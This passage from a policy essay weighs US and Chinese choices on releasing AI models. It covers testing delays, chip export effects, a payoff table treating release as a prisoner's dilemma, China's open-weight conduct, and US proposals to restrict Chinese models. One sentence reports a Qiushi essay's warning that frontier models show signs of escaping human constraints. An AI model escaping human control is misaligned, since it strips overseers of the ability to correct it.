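This is a good answer to the claim that testing would lose the race, but it addresses only part of what Sacks fears. A queue delays releases as well as adding to their cost. The government's request for a limited launch delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by 12 days in the summer of 2026, and a slow agency could take much longer. A laboratory can still use a model for its own research while it waits, so the delay hurts its customers and revenue more than its technical lead. Alexander also did not estimate the cost of withholding a model indefinitely, which could be far greater than the cost of testing it.

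Alexander also compares safety rules with chip sales. IFP projects that in 2026, smuggling at its usual rate would cut the American advantage in new computing power from 31 times to 10, and allowing sales of advanced chips to China would cut it to about 2. Alexander points out that Sacks had worked to loosen chip controls. Sacks could still be right about regulation, but anyone who worries that safety rules would reduce the American lead by 2 per cent should worry much more about chip sales that would eliminate most of it.

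### When each side would restrict if the other did

Whether one-sided restraint makes sense depends on what each country gains from release. Suppose two countries each have a powerful model and must decide whether to restrict or release it. The table gives the value of each outcome to the country making the choice, and the same values apply to the other country's choice.

| The country's choice | If its rival restricts | If its rival releases |
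|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 3 | 1 |
| Release | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. If the rival restricts, releasing yields 4 instead of 3, and if the rival releases, it yields 2 instead of 1. Both countries therefore release and get 2, although each would get 3 if both restricted. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and Sacks's position makes sense if these payoffs are right. A promise to restrict would not help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

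Now suppose that releasing alone pays only 2.5, perhaps because criminals would use the model against the country that published it. A country whose rival restricts does better to restrict as well, since 3 is more than 2.5. If its rival releases, it still does better to release. Both countries might restrict or both might release, depending on what each expects. If p is the chance that the rival will restrict, restricting is the better choice when

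3p + (1 − p) > 2.5p + 2(1 − p),

which means that p must be more than two-thirds. Each country would have to be fairly confident in the other, and an agreement could supply that confidence. Open release is unusually easy to check, because a country can't secretly publish a model to the whole world. It could, however, secretly give one to its army.

Both versions assume that restricting alone is the worst outcome, which is doubtful for open weights. When China publishes a model, Americans can download it. A country that keeps its best models private while its rival publishes can use both countries' models. It may lose customers and influence, but not capability. The United States was roughly in this position throughout 2026, with its best models closed and China's open, and it remained ahead. If restricting alone were worth more than 2, and releasing alone only 2.5, a country would do better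 to restrict no matter what its rival did.

### What China's own conduct suggests

China's behaviour up to November 2026 looks more like the first version. Its companies kept publishing their best models even though the leading American laboratories did not. With the second set of numbers, China would have done better to restrict release too.

But the numbers may differ from one model to another. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that the Chinese government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider the risks unacceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because surveillance and identity checks already make it hard to organise online. A growing threat of cyberattacks on China might change their minds, but it had not done so by November, when Moonshot published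 the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro despite that model's hacking ability.

Publishing model weights also suits Chinese companies because other people then supply the chips to run the models. Webster notes that these companies are short of chips and struggle to serve customers while training their next models. If they had more chips, they might prefer to sell access, as American laboratories do.

President Xi Jinping has endorsed both openness and control. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he urged his audience to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", but also called for security and measures against loss of control. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that he also asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two aims, and adds that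 Chinese officials were already using the phrase about openness in 2017, before today's language models existed.

There are also signs that China may keep its best models at home. Jamison cited reports in July that Beijing was considering tighter controls on exporting them, and in October the government proposed rules on deploying abroad any model that contains restricted technology. These plans count against the claim that China will never restrict release. But China might adopt them to protect its own technology whatever the United States does, so they don't amount to an offer of mutual restraint. They also weaken the adoption argument, because people in other countries can't build on models that China keeps to itself. Jamison sees this as an opportunity for American companies to win those users.

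In November Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Although it does not commit the government to anything, its publication in such an official journal suggests that some of the leadership takes the danger seriously, as the second version of the example requires.

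Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen later that month. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither statement would give either side much confidence about what the other will release.

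Releasing most of the models that either country has built so far probably benefits the releasing country, at least if it is behind. The second version is more plausible for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. American restraint on such a model could be part of a bargain, and Sacks's prediction that China will not adopt the same constraints would be worth testing in negotiations before anyone relied on it.

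### The proposals to ban Chinese models

Concern about dependence has also led to proposals to keep Chinese models out of the United States. In July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared, administration officials discussed ways to discourage American companies from using them. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, the officials were considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and security warnings as alternatives to an outright ban.

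The year before, the Commerce Department had considered the stronger measure of adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply organisations on the list, and according to the summary, a listing would effectively block American access to the laboratories' technology. It might not block access to open weights, since people can still download models from Zhipu, which is already on the list.

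Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about selling chips to China, but neither supported banning open models. Nvidia set out its objection in the July letter, whose signatories accept that open weights carry real risks but write that the right response "is not to prohibit open weights". They warn that premature restrictions could reduce competition or drive innovation overseas. A ban limited to Chinese models would have had some of the same effects, since most of the best open models were Chinese.

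Amodei thought a ban would miss the danger. It would do nothing about the models that Chinese security services use, and legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing open models. He wrote that a ban would instead protect American AI companies from competition. Anthropic would benefit from that protection, so his opposition goes against its commercial interest. A ban on using Chinese models in American power stations or government offices would be easier to defend, because it would address the risk of hidden flaws without stopping a delivery company from using a Chinese model for customer service.

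The House committees proposed something close to this on 20 November. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with a narrow process for exceptions, from federal systems and contract work. Smalley reports that they also want a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. Without such a list, a company may not know that its software contains a Chinese model, and a ban would be hard to enforce.

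In September a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation, but by mid-October it had not put any company on the Entity List for this reason. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a narrower approach that combines technical defences against distillation, limits on government purchasing and support for American competitors.

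No general ban was in force in early December 2026, and the administration's most recent proposal was milder. Reuters reported on 18 November that officials had discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger American industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.
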